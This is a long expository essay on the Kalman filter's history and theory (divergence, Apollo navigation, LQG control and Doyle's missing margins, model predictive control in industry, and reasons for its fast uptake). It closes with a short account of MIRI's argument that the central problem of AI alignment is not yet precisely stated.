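A single bad reading can ruin an estimate, so most filters reject a measurement if its residual is too large compared with its predicted standard deviation. This protects a healthy filter but can make a diverging one fail completely. With a limit of three standard deviations, the filter with the drifting object would be rejecting about half its readings by step 60. The estimate would then move even less, the residuals would grow, and soon the filter would reject every reading. *Kalman filter error growth*, a discussion on the forum for the orbit software Orekit, describes an orbit filter that reached this point after about 50 simulated hours.

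An overly large correction can have the same effect. If an accurate measurement moves a poor estimate too far, the filter may reject the good measurements that follow. Carpenter and D'Souza therefore recommend calculating the corrections from all the measurements taken at one moment before changing the estimate. They also want ground controllers to be able to override the rejection test.

Residuals are more useful in groups. If the model is right, they average zero, are uncorrelated from one step to the next, and have the spread the filter predicts. For the drifting object, the average of the residuals is about three standard deviations from zero by the 25th reading, when the estimate is only 1.2 km off and a test of single residuals would usually still accept the readings. A group test involves some delay, and it produces false alarms if the limits are tight.

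No test of residuals can find an error that doesn't affect them. In the example with the biased instrument, the estimate is wrong by the full bias, yet the residuals look perfect because the readings agree with one another. Two mistakes can also offset each other, as when an engineer overstates the instrument's errors and understates the disturbances. And if the filter has rejected the large residuals, the rest will look better than they should. Finding such errors requires a different instrument or an independent estimate.

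### Why engineers could use it anyway

The theory is still incomplete for the nonlinear filters that spacecraft use. Carpenter and D'Souza describe the extended Kalman filter's covariance matrix as an approximation at best. They add that no known method can compute whether a nonlinear system is observable from every starting point, so the filter may fail to converge from some of them. In the foreword to their handbook, the engineer Robert Bishop calls the filter ad hoc and its tuning "largely an art form".

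Yet the editors also write that NASA has flown such filters on dozens of missions in the Gemini and Apollo era, well over a hundred Shuttle missions and many robotic ones, "without a failure ever attributed to an EKF" (an extended Kalman filter). This is strong evidence that the filter can be made reliable in practice, but weaker evidence about the filter alone, because these missions also had ground tracking, crews and backup procedures. The count also leaves out any cases where someone noticed a bad estimate and stepped in.

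Engineers used simulation to check much of what they couldn't check with theory. They could compare the filter's reported error with the real one, and change one assumption at a time to find out which mattered. They could do this because they knew the physics well enough to simulate it, but a simulation tests only the errors that someone thought to include. In IBM's simulations of sixteen orbits, the landmark filters diverged after eight to twelve orbits from rounding alone, and those runs left out errors in the gravity and drag models. Bishop complains that many of the tools of the Apollo and Shuttle era, including repeated random simulations and sensitivity analysis, have "seemingly been lost in time".

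Backups made the remaining errors survivable. The handbook recommends that a spacecraft keep a second record of its path that no measurement has altered since the filter started, so that the filter can restart from it. It also recommends that ground controllers be able to reset the covariance matrix without changing the estimate, and to send new tuning values during the flight. On Apollo, ground controllers had their own estimate, and the navigator could reject a correction.

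Finally, errors usually became visible before they did harm. When Apollo 8's onboard estimate predicted a path below the Moon's surface, the spacecraft was still far away, and Mission Control had a better estimate. The crew of a coasting spacecraft has hours to notice a bad estimate, but an automatic controller may act on one many times a second. Some controllers built around the Kalman filter later proved fragile.

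## State-space control: quick in aerospace, slow in factories

A feedback controller compares what a system is doing with what it should be doing, and acts on the difference. Kalman worked on control as well as estimation. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, describe the filter article as one of three major papers he wrote in 1960. The other two set out a general theory of controlled systems and a way to calculate the best feedback. This approach, called state-space control, spread quickly in aerospace, but most chemical plants and oil refineries did without it.

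### Feedback before 1960

The simplest common controller has three terms. Suppose a valve controls the steam that heats a tank, and $e$ is the difference between the desired temperature and the measured one. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller sets the valve to

$$u = K_P\, e + K_I \int e\, dt + K_D \frac{de}{dt}.$$

The first term responds to the present error. The second keeps growing as long as an error persists, so it removes constant offsets. The third responds to how fast the error is changing, which can damp oscillations. An engineer can adjust the three gains on the running plant without writing down any equations for it.

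For more difficult systems, engineers measured the frequency response by feeding sine waves into a device and recording how much it amplified and delayed each one. Delay is dangerous in a feedback loop because a correction that arrives half a cycle late adds to the error. Engineers could plot these measurements and read off the gain margin (the factor by which the loop's amplification could change before the loop became unstable) and the phase margin (the extra delay the loop could tolerate, in degrees of a cycle). The plot therefore showed how much error in the model the loop could tolerate.

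According to Bernhard and Deschamps, the theory of the time covered only linear systems with constant properties, and mostly those with one input and one output. Kalman described a system by its state, which made it natural to handle several inputs and outputs, and properties that change over time.

### Controllability and the optimal regulator

In state-space form, a controlled system without noise is

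$$\frac{dx}{dt} = A x + B u, \qquad y = C x.$$

Here $u$ is the control, such as a thruster's force, and $B$ describes how it acts on the state. The matrices $A$ and $C$ correspond to $F$ and $H$ in the filter's equations.

A system is controllable if some choice of $u$ over time can bring it from any state to zero. For constant matrices and $n$ numbers in the state, Kalman's test is whether the matrix

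$$\begin{pmatrix} B & AB & A^2B & \cdots & A^{n-1}B \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank $n$, meaning that its columns reach every direction of the state. Take a spacecraft on a straight line, with a position and a velocity. A thruster changes only the velocity, but the velocity then changes the position:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} B & AB \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

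The rank is 2, so the crew can correct both position and velocity with one thruster. An imaginary device that shifted the position directly would give a rank of 1, and the crew could never correct the velocity with it. Kalman showed that a system is controllable exactly when a second system, with the transposed matrices, is observable.

The optimal regulator is the feedback that minimizes a quadratic cost,

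$$J = \int_0^\infty \left( x^T Q x + u^T R u \right) dt.$$

$Q$ and $R$ are no longer noise covariances here. They are weights, which the designer chooses to say how bad deviations are and how expensive it is to use the control. The best control is $u = -Lx$ with $L = R^{-1}B^TP$, where $P$ solves

$$A^T P + P A - P B R^{-1} B^T P + Q = 0.$$

This is the equation for the filter's steady covariance matrix, with the matrices transposed and weights in place of noise, so the same software can solve both problems.

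An example with a single number shows why the solution is optimal. Suppose a deviation grows according to $dx/dt = x + u$, and the cost is the integral of $3x^2 + u^2$. The equation for $P$ becomes $2p - p^2 + 3 = 0$, so $p = 3$. Simple algebra then gives

$$3x^2 + u^2 = (u + 3x)^2 - \frac{d}{dt}\left(3x^2\right).$$

If $x$ starts at $x_0$ and ends at zero, the last term contributes $3x_0^2$ to the total cost, regardless of the control used in between. The squared term is never negative, so the cost is lowest when $u = -3x$, which makes that term zero. The deviation then shrinks according to $dx/dt = -2x$.

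This regulator still works as long as the actuator has more than a third of the strength the designer assumed. *Control System Design*, lecture slides on the method by Bernhardsson and Åström, gives the general guarantee. An optimal regulator that measures the whole state stays stable if the gain is at least half the assumed value, and it has a phase margin of 60 degrees.

### Joining the regulator to the filter

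The regulator needs the whole state, but instruments usually measure only part of it. The obvious solution is to use the Kalman filter's estimate as if it were the true state:

$$u = -L\hat{x}.$$

In 1960, Kalman proposed combining his filter with a regulator. When the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, an engineer can design the two separately and still get the lowest expected cost. Joseph and Tou proved this in 1961 for systems that move in discrete steps, and Wonham published a more general proof for continuous time in 1968. Engineers call the combination linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control.

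The 1961 Ames plan for navigating to the Moon already separated estimation from control in a similar way. Bernhard and Deschamps write that the Apollo program, which began around the time of Kalman's papers, used his control theory extensively through software called the Automatic Synthesis Program. In their view, practitioners have seldom adopted brand new theory so quickly for such an important project. But they don't say what engineers designed with the software, so this is weaker evidence than the flight records for the filter. Bernhardsson and Åström also list the space program and aircraft design as uses of LQG control, and note that these fields often had good models.

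### A controller with a one percent margin

Engineers knew by the 1970s that the optimal regulator had good margins when it measured the whole state. They were less sure whether any guarantee survived when a Kalman filter estimated the state. John Doyle settled the question in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), a two-page note whose entire abstract is "There are none." He was working for Honeywell at the time, with support from the US Navy's research office.

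Doyle's proof is an example with two numbers in the state:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without control, both numbers grow exponentially, and the second also drives the first. The actuator acts only on the second number, and the instrument measures only the first. The controller is designed to minimize the integral of $q(x_1 + x_2)^2 + u^2$. Random disturbances of strength $\sigma$ affect both numbers equally, and the measurement noise has strength 1.

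The regulator multiplies each estimated number by $f$, and the filter multiplies the residual by $d$ to correct each number, where

$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}.$$

If both weights are 60, both gains are 10. Now suppose the real actuator is $m$ times as strong as the model assumes. The filter keeps predicting with the assumed strength. The complete system has four numbers, two true and two estimated, and any deviation is a mixture of terms $e^{st}$, where $s$ is a root of

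$$s^4 + 16 s^3 + 66 s^2 + (200m - 184)\, s + (101 - 100m) = 0.$$

The system can be stable only if every coefficient is positive, which requires $m$ to lie between 0.92 and 1.01. That condition is not sufficient, and the full test raises the lower limit to about 0.93. An actuator 2% stronger than the designer assumed therefore makes the system unstable. If the regulator could measure both numbers directly, the same gains would work for any $m$ above 0.2.

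Other weights don't help much. The upper limit is $1 + 1/(df)$, and $d$ and $f$ are always greater than 4, so the limit is always below 1.0625. Larger weights bring it closer to 1. Doyle pointed out that many engineers had regarded increasing the weights as an informal way to make a design less sensitive to errors, but here it made the design more sensitive.

Doyle's result is consistent with the proof that LQG control is optimal. LQG control minimizes a cost function averaged over random disturbances and measurement errors, assuming the model is correct. An optimal design can therefore still fail if the actuator is 2% stronger than the model assumes. Frequency plots had shown engineers their margins, but the LQG criterion didn't include margins. Doyle concluded that LQG designers would have to check them for each design, as users of the older methods did.

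Doyle also suggested fixing this by designing the filter with fictitious noise, as engineers already did to prevent divergence. In this example, the designer has to pretend that the disturbances are very strong and act only through the actuator. With an assumed strength of a million and the same regulator, the system stays stable for $m$ between about 0.27 and 3.1. Like any added noise, this makes the estimate less accurate when the model is right.

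Robust control, which grew into a large field in the following years, made the model's errors part of the problem. The designer states how far the real system might differ from the model, and then looks for a controller that works for every system within that range. Suppose the actuator's response to a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ may be off by a fraction up to $\delta(\omega)$. An error of this kind acts like an extra push of up to $\delta$ times the controller's command. If $T(\omega)$ is the size of the controller's response to a push of size 1, the extra push can sustain itself only if $T\delta$ is at least 1. A design that is stable with the assumed model therefore stays stable for all the allowed errors if

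$$T(\omega)\,\delta(\omega) < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency.}$$

In Doyle's example, $T$ is 100 for a constant push, so the design tolerates errors of less than 1%. To allow for errors of 20%, a designer would have to keep $T$ below 5. Keeping $T$ that low usually reduces performance somewhat when the model is right, and someone has to supply a believable $\delta$.

### Why chemical plants were different

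Engineers can often write accurate equations for a spacecraft or an aircraft. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) contrasts this with refineries and chemical plants, where LQG control had little impact. Every processing unit is different, so building a model from physics and chemistry is rarely worth the expense, and the unit's behavior changes as its catalyst ages.

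Alan Foss, a chemical engineer at Berkeley, had made a broader complaint thirty years earlier in *Critique of Chemical Process Control Theory* (1973). He argued that theorists had not yet addressed the problems that plants had. The gap between theory and practice was real, in his view, but "inverted", because many people thought practitioners were the ones who had fallen behind.

Foss used a methanol plant as an example. To remove inert gas from the reactor loop, an operator increases the flow of purged gas. But that gas is also a large part of the fuel for a furnace upstream, so the change disturbs the furnace temperature, then the steam it produces, then the compressors that run on the steam. The furnace takes about 20 minutes to respond to heat. Nobody knows exactly how much coke has built up on its catalyst, and the amount varies between furnaces.

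Instruments could measure only a small fraction of the variables, often after a long delay. Yet Foss found that nearly all chemical engineers' papers on optimal feedback assumed perfect measurements of the entire state. A Kalman filter could in principle estimate the rest, but for the 40 to 60 variables Foss had in mind, its covariance matrix would have between 820 and 1,830 distinct numbers, compared with 21 for a coasting spacecraft. The filter would also need a good model and the covariances of the noise, which Foss said were hard to determine and often fictitious.

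The quadratic cost function was another problem. A plant's owners want safe operation, a steady product and profit, and these can conflict. Theorists usually chose a weighted sum of squares because it made the problem solvable, so Foss called the result "arbitrary optimal". The feedback system might also become unstable if an instrument failed and some of the gains dropped to zero.

For Foss, the central question was which variables to measure, which valves to adjust, and how to connect them. Optimal control assumed that someone had already made those choices. Foss saw considerable merit in state estimation and thought LQG control could give useful guidance. But nobody had yet developed either for the special problems of chemical plants, and Foss thought that people with experience of such plants would have to do it.

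### Writing the limits into the problem

Oil companies and their contractors were already developing another method, now called model predictive control. Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their version in 1973, and Richalet and colleagues presented a separately developed one at a conference in 1976. Theorists had described the basic idea in the 1960s, but Qin and Badgwell stress that industry drove the work.

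The economics of refining explain much of the design. A refinery unit often earns the most when it runs right at a limit, such as the highest temperature its walls can stand. If the limit is 500 °C and the temperature varies with a standard deviation of 3 °C, an operator who wants to stay two standard deviations below the limit has to aim for 494 °C. A controller that cuts the standard deviation to 1 °C lets the operator aim for 498 °C. Richalet and colleagues argued that most of the profit comes from moving the target, not from the steadier temperature itself.

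LQG control has no way to state a limit. It penalizes large deviations, but it treats one degree above the limit the same as one degree below, and it assumes that valves can move as far as the formula demands. A model predictive controller instead solves a new problem at every step, for example

$$\min_{u_1,\dots,u_N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left[ (y_j - r)^2 + \rho\,(u_j - u_{j-1})^2 \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_{\min} \le u_j \le u_{\max}, \;\; y_j \le y_{\max}.$$

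Here $y_j$ is the predicted temperature $j$ steps ahead, $r$ the target, $u_j$ the planned valve setting and $\rho$ a penalty on large valve movements. The controller makes only the first planned move, then takes a new measurement and plans again.

Planning ahead matters when a valve has little power. Suppose a reactor is 10 degrees below its limit and warming by 4 degrees per minute. Each minute, the valve can change the rate of warming by at most 1 degree per minute. The table compares a plan that includes the limits with an optimal regulator that weights temperature, rate and control equally. Temperatures are relative to the reactor's limit.

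| Minute | Regulator, if the valve had no limit | Regulator with the real valve | Plan that includes the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 1 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| 2 | −2.8 | −2.8 | −3 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The regulator starts gently because its formula assumes it can act more strongly later than the real valve allows. The only safe plan is to use the valve fully from the first minute.

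The early versions also did not need a physical model. Engineers moved one valve a little, recorded how each measured quantity responded over time, and used these curves to predict the effect of any sequence of moves. This works only for plants that settle by themselves. The first version Shell's engineers published had no limits, which they added later. Richalet's version included limits on both valves and measured quantities from the start. It was used on a distillation column at a refinery, where it reportedly brought in $150,000 a year, and at a power station and a PVC plant.

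Solving an optimization problem at every step takes a lot of computing, but refinery units change slowly, so the computer has about a minute for each solution. By 1999 vendors reported more than 4,600 applications, over twice as many as five years earlier. Vendors defined an application as they liked, so the total is only a rough guide. Refining accounted for 67% of the applications that Qin and Badgwell could classify. The largest controller handled 603 measured quantities and 283 inputs.

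Part of Kalman's theory eventually entered refineries through these products. Most of them corrected their predictions crudely, by assuming that the latest prediction error would stay the same. Qin and Badgwell recommended using the Kalman filter instead, as one of Shell's later products already did.

### What industry uses

In the newest broad survey, from 2018, the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) asked the members of its industry committee, about 80 people, to rate the impact of various control methods and the impact they expected five years later. The results are in IFAC (2019).

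| Method | Rated high impact in 2018 | Expected high impact in five years |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 78% |
| System identification (building models from data) | 65% | 72% |
| Estimation and filtering | 64% | 63% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 42% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 44% |

These are respondents' opinions, not counts of controllers, and they vary by industry. Between 30% and 35% of respondents from aerospace rated robust, nonlinear and adaptive control as having had high impact, compared with about 10% of those from the process industries.

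PID controllers still make up the overwhelming majority of control loops in the process industries, according to the review *The people behind feedback and machines* (2026). *Towards Standardising PID Controllers in the Process Industry* (Bauer, Sundström and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single plant usually has hundreds or thousands of them. In many plants, a model predictive controller chooses the targets and PID controllers move the valves to reach them. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), PID control succeeded because it works reasonably well in most applications, usually without a model, and is fairly easy to tune.

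Academic research did help PID control spread. In the 1980s Karl Åström and Tore Hägglund developed a method that tunes the controller automatically. It switches the input back and forth to make the plant oscillate slightly, and calculates the gains from the oscillation. Hägglund (2026), in *Lessons Learned during 50 Years in Control*, credits the project's success to close collaboration with instrument makers and the people who used their products. The researchers repeatedly wanted something advanced when the companies wanted something simple, and Hägglund says the companies were right because they knew the operators.

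## Why the uptake was fast: competing explanations

The uptake lag of a theory is the time from its publication to its use in a working system. For the Kalman filter, published in March 1960, this lag ranges from under two years to about twelve, depending on what counts as use.

| Date | Event | Time since March 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| November 1961 | Ames engineers finish their report on a simulated flight around the Moon | 1 year 8 months |
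| About 1963–64 | Kalman's form becomes standard in engineering papers on control under random disturbances | 3 to 4 years |
| 1968 | MIT's operations plan lists the navigation programs for crewed lunar flights | 8 years |
| December 1968 | Apollo 8 tests the onboard filter on the way to the Moon and back | 8 years 9 months |
| February 1970 | A NATO textbook has chapters on filters for the C-5 and other aircraft | 9 years 11 months |
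| 1972 | Ames flight-tests a square-root filter on an aircraft's computer | 12 years |

The usual story of rapid uptake best fits the first twenty months, which led to a simulation rather than a working system. Measured from March 1960 to Apollo 8 in December 1968, uptake took almost nine years. One reason for the longer lag, according to Grewal and Andrews (2010) in *Applications of Kalman Filtering in Aerospace 1960 to the Present*, is that astronauts' lives were at stake, so engineers had to prove that the filter was effective and reliable before anyone could use it.

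Kalman's formulation of the problem spread well before the filter flew. *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems* (Greensite, 1967), a report for NASA by the aircraft maker General Dynamics, dated the change to the previous three or four years and called the theory "virtually classical in a very short time".

No single date marks when the filter's use in aircraft became routine. Hampton dated its first uses in aircraft with several navigation sensors to only a few years after Kalman's papers. By 1970, AGARD had published chapters on the C-5, on aligning the navigation systems of carrier aircraft, and on navigation at sea.

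The uptake in the twenty months before the Ames report may have had different causes from the uptake in the seven years after it. Several older methods resembled Kalman's, but most spread slowly or hardly at all, so they are useful for testing the explanations.

### Filters before Kalman's

In 1880 the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele was working on the distance from Copenhagen to Lund in Sweden. Thiele thought that part of the error in such measurements came from the instrument itself, whose position wandered a little from one reading to the next. Lauritzen (1981), in *Time Series Analysis in 1880*, describes how Thiele estimated the wandering position. Let $p$ be the variance of the prediction and $r$ that of the new reading $z_n$. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and the reading:

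$$\hat{x}_n = \frac{r\,\hat{x}_{n-1} + p\,z_n}{p + r}.$$

This equals the old estimate plus $p/(p+r)$ times the residual, which is the Kalman filter for a single number. Thiele then worked backward through the readings so later readings could improve the earlier estimates. He also estimated the two variances from the data by repeating the whole calculation three or four times. Kalman's filter assumes the engineer already knows them.

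Other statisticians more or less ignored the paper. Lauritzen thinks this was partly Thiele's fault, because he made few concessions to readers and expected them to have an exceptional command of least squares. Contemporaries had little chance of seeing why the work mattered. Later statisticians might have, but by then most research was going on in England and the United States, where nobody thought to look for such a method in the work of a Danish astronomer. But Helmert's 1907 textbook included a short account of it, and geodesists learned statistics from that book for decades.

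More step-by-step methods appeared in the 1950s. In 1950, the statistician Robin Plackett published one for ordinary least squares with unknowns that don't change, but it attracted little attention. AGARD repeats another writer's claim that Follin did the first work on the newer kind of filter in about 1955. Peter Swerling described a procedure similar to Kalman's in a 1958 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. It reached more readers in 1959 through the *Journal of the Astronautical Sciences*. Even so, AGARD credits Kalman's paper with starting widespread interest in the subject.

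In Moscow, Ruslan Stratonovich was developing a more general theory at about the same time. It covers nonlinear systems and includes the continuous version of Kalman's filter as a special case. Stratonovich's equations follow the probability of every possible state, rather than an estimate and a covariance matrix. For a spacecraft whose state has six numbers, even a coarse grid with 20 values for each would require updating $20^6$, or 64 million, probabilities, while Kalman's filter stores 27 numbers.

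Kalman was therefore not the first to correct an estimate one reading at a time. According to Greensite, the advance was to describe the problem through states and transitions, which made the mathematics much simpler and greatly widened the range of problems it could handle.

### A specified problem inside an unspecified mission

Richard Battin's recollections complicate the explanation that the uptake was fast because NASA had a completely specified problem. Battin led the work on Apollo's navigation software at MIT, and NASA signed the contract for Apollo's guidance system with MIT in August 1961. He recalls in *Oral History Transcript* (2000) that there was no statement of work and that MIT's proposal was about eleven pages long. When people asked how such a small computer could do the job, the engineers replied, "We don't know what the job is". They worked out the requirements themselves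 and then had to convince NASA that they were right.

They didn't yet know how the astronauts would land. The whole spacecraft might descend to the Moon and fly back, or NASA might first assemble it in Earth orbit. According to Battin, the plan for a separate lunar module that would return to a mother ship came more than a year after work began.

None of this changed the estimation problem much. A coasting spacecraft has the same six unknowns and obeys the same law of gravity however its crew intends to land. Smith and colleagues had also stated the problem for any sequence of measurements, of whatever quantities the designer chose. When the lunar module later needed radar, engineers could add the radar measurements and keep the rest of the filter. NASA didn't need to specify the whole mission first, because estimation was an important part of it that could be stated precisely and would stay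 largely the same when other parts changed.

Norbert Wiener's wartime research shows what can happen when even that part is incomplete. An anti-aircraft gunner has to aim where the target will be when the shell arrives. Wiener was trying to predict that position, and he had a definite criterion and a clear test of success. His report circulated as a classified document in 1942, and the public version came out in 1949. His predictor apparently never went into service during the war. Engineers later used parts of the theory, for example to calculate gust loads on airplanes, but Greensite wrote that its use in engineering had been "very limited" until a few years before 1967.

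No law reliably predicted how the gunner's target would move. Physics limits how sharply an aircraft can turn, but the pilot decides whether to turn. Wiener had to use statistics from past flights instead, and these describe a new pilot only if that pilot flies like the earlier ones. The path of a spacecraft with its engine off does not depend on a pilot's choices. The comparison therefore supports the view that a specified problem speeds uptake, as long as the specification includes a good model of how the unknowns change. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wiener's theory was also hard to compute and hard to read.

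Refineries are a cleaner comparison because the theory there was Kalman's own. Refinery engineers lacked accurate models of their plants and made little use of his theory.

Thiele's case shows that a good specification isn't enough to get a method adopted. He had specified the unknowns, how they changed, the error statistics and a criterion, and he had real data. He solved the problem, but almost nobody else used his solution.

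### Computers on the ground and on board

Digital computers make a step-by-step method attractive, and AGARD says their growing use stimulated work on such methods in the 1950s. This would explain why Follin, Swerling and Kalman arrived at similar procedures within about five years of each other.

But step-by-step methods were useful before digital computers. Thiele had 74 readings, and solving 74 simultaneous equations by ordinary elimination takes about 135,000 multiplications, too many to do by hand. With the step-by-step method, Lauritzen writes, a table of reciprocals and a simple calculator were enough. The shortage of computing power in 1880 made the method more valuable, yet it didn't spread. However, Thiele was estimating one changing quantity from readings he already had. A spacecraft crew needs six numbers and a covariance matrix during the flight, which is far too much to calculate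 by hand.

Computers also don't explain why engineers took up Kalman's version instead of Swerling's. The Ames group ran its simulation on an IBM 704, which IBM had announced in 1954, so machines good enough to test a filter were available when Swerling published.

The situation on board was different. According to Battin, MIT's 1961 design for a flight computer had 4,000 words of fixed memory and 250 words of erasable memory. By the time Apollo flew, the engineers had increased both roughly eight- or ninefold. Fraser (2016), an engineer who worked for Battin from 1964, recalls in the memorial *Richard H. Battin* that the first attempts to run the filter on the flight computer still failed because its word length was too short. Battin gave the problem to James Potter, a new employee, who returned a few weeks later with the square-root filter.

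Ground computers were powerful enough to use the theory in 1960, but the flight computer had to be made more capable first. That is one reason it took twenty months to reach simulation and almost nine years to reach flight.

Stratonovich's theory is the best evidence that computing matters. Following a whole distribution became much more practical in the 1990s, more than thirty years after his first papers, with methods that represent the probabilities with many random samples. Computers were far more powerful by then. His work also had to cross the language barrier and the Cold War, but even with a translation, Apollo's computer could not have held 64 million probabilities.

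### Apollo's money and deadline

In May 1961, President Kennedy announced the goal of landing on the Moon. By then Schmidt had been working on lunar navigation for about two years and had met Kalman. The new urgency may have sped up the writing of the Ames report, which came out six months after the speech, but it can't have caused the search for a method.

The early MIT work was cheap. It began with a study of an unmanned flight to photograph Mars, which three or four people did under a clause in an Air Force missile contract that let them spend some time on other guidance problems. When they took the design to Washington, NASA gave them a six-month contract for $50,000, which Battin remembered as enough to keep "a handful of us" busy.

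Money and urgency mattered much more after 1961. NASA gave MIT the contract eleven weeks after Kennedy's speech, without competitive bidding. The contract paid for the larger computer and for years of programming and testing, without which the filter could not have flown in 1968. The same group had also designed a Mars spacecraft, which Battin and others had expected NASA to fund, but it never got beyond a design and a wooden model. The comparison isn't exact, since Mars is a harder destination, but the group had much the same navigation ideas for both.

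The space race as a whole is harder to rule out. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the United States created NASA the next year. Sputnik prompted the Mars study, and NASA was paying Schmidt's group in 1959. Faget recalled that navigation was already one of the main concerns about a flight to the Moon. Anyone with a promising method therefore had an interested customer, even without a deadline.

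Funding and urgency don't guarantee uptake either. Wiener's project had a war behind it.

### People who could read the theory

Kalman's paper was difficult. Song reports that Schmidt had trouble understanding it, although he believed it would solve the lunar problem. Schmidt ran the group that needed the method and could assign people to work on it. They turned the mathematics into a program and a report that other engineers could follow.

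Battin was unusually well prepared for the same task. He had a doctorate in applied mathematics and years of experience with missile guidance, and in 1956 he and his colleague Halcombe Laning had published a textbook on random processes in automatic control.

Thiele had no such interpreter among the statisticians of his time. Greensite writes that the extensions of Wiener's theory were too mathematically sophisticated for most engineers, until textbooks written for control engineers helped somewhat. Both cases support the idea that translation matters. Helmert's textbook is a partial counterexample, because it explained Thiele's method to geodesists for decades but the method stayed within their profession. Someone also has to take a theory to people who have a new use for it, as Kalman did when he visited Ames.

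Battin learned of Kalman's paper from Schmidt, so Ames and MIT are not independent examples. If Kalman and Schmidt had not met in 1960, both groups might have learned of the theory later. SpaceRef's obituary of Schmidt calls their contact a stroke of luck. If uptake was fast because of a chance meeting, its speed is not evidence about the theory or the problem.

Fraser disputes this account. He writes that Battin devised the filter before reading Kalman's work, because the Mars study needed a way to combine old measurements with new ones. If that is true, MIT invented the method independently, and Apollo's onboard filter was not an example of rapid uptake. A well-stated problem would have mattered more than Kalman's theory.

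Battin's own report from the time is better evidence than Fraser's memorial. In it, he claimed independence only from Schmidt's work, not from Kalman's theory. Fraser joined Battin's group three years after that report and wrote the memorial more than fifty years after it. He also dates Kennedy's speech to 1962 instead of 1961. Battin may still have had an unpublished method before he saw Kalman's paper and been generous with credit.

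### The last step in a long line

By 1960 engineers needed to add only a little to least squares to solve the lunar navigation problem. NASA's *Theory and Application of Kalman Filtering*, a notice for designers of communications and control systems, described the filter as a unified extension of least squares, Wiener's theory and other established methods.

Potter and Stern's *Statistical Filtering of Space Navigation Measurements* compared the criteria that designers had used to estimate a spacecraft's state and showed that they all lead to the same filter if the problem is linear. Engineers could therefore start from different criteria and arrive at the same filter, so somebody would probably have found it soon even without Kalman.

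Choosing an earlier starting point makes the lag much longer.

| Starting point | Years to the Ames report of November 1961 | Years to Apollo 8 in December 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Thiele's paper, 1880 | 81 | 88 |
| Wiener's report, 1942 | 20 | 27 |
| Follin's work, about 1955 | 6 | 13 |
| Swerling's report, 1958 | 3 | 10 |
| Kalman's paper, March 1960 | 1.7 | 8.8 |

Counting all 81 years as delay would be unfair, because the Ames engineers did not work from Thiele's paper, and his method handled only a single number with a very simple law of change. But only part of what Ames used was as recent as twenty months old. Most of the ideas had been familiar for decades, so the engineers had little to learn before they could try the new part. A theory that introduces all of its basic concepts at once would probably take longer to put into use.

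Being a late step doesn't ensure quick uptake. Swerling's procedure came almost as late as Kalman's, was similar in content, and appeared in a journal for people who worked on spaceflight. Its smaller influence suggests that the generality of Kalman's theory, or his visit to Ames, mattered. The effects of the two can't be separated, because Kalman presented the theory during that visit.

### A case chosen for its success

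The five explanations are hard to separate because the conditions behind them were all present at Ames in 1960 and 1961. Ames had a precise problem, a computer that could test solutions, money from a new space agency, a branch chief willing to struggle through a hard paper, and a theory that built on familiar methods. Without any one of these, the work might have been delayed by months or by decades, and a single case can't show which.

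The comparisons can rule out some simple answers. Thiele's case shows that a precise problem was not enough by itself, and Swerling's shows the same for digital computers. But the comparisons can't show which combination of factors is enough. Each case also differs from the Ames case in several ways at once. Wiener's, for example, differs in its model, mathematics and computing.

People also remember the Kalman filter as an example of fast uptake because engineers adopted it quickly. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new theories have all five advantages, and that engineers quickly adopt 5 of those 20 and none of the other 95. Anyone who studied only the successes would find all five advantages every time, even though three quarters of the theories with those advantages were not quickly adopted.

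The precursors are a biased sample too. Historians found most of them by searching earlier work for methods that resembled Kalman's. Lauritzen could recognize what Thiele had done because the procedure already had a name, and because he was studying hormone levels in pregnancy, which Thiele's model happened to fit. An equally good method that nobody reinvented would probably still be unknown.

A fairer test would start with theories chosen without regard to how they turned out, such as every new method in the 1960 volume of the journal that published Kalman's paper. Historians could record which of the five advantages each method had at the time, and only then check which were in working systems by 1970.

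## The argument that alignment's central problem is not yet stated

The Ames engineers could write their problem down before they had a good way to solve it. Researchers in agent foundations argue that nobody can yet do this for the central problem of AI alignment, which is how to build an AI system more capable than people that reliably pursues the task its makers chose. The best-known case for this view is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. In MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares and colleagues wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that they were still confused about how to name this one.

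### Deconfusion

MIRI calls the remedy deconfusion, which Soares describes as making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example is infinity. At age ten, he wondered how infinity plus 8 could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor and others later resolved this by defining two collections as the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. By that definition, adding eight things to an endless list leaves its size unchanged, and subtracting infinity has no definite result.

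Soares finds a similar problem in alignment. A program that plays Go reasons only about the board, so nobody expects it to take over the world. Some dangers seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say what reasoning about the real world means. It can't require knowing the equations of physics, since ancient people reasoned well without them. If it means having an internal picture of reality, someone has to explain why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a picture of a chessboard doesn't.

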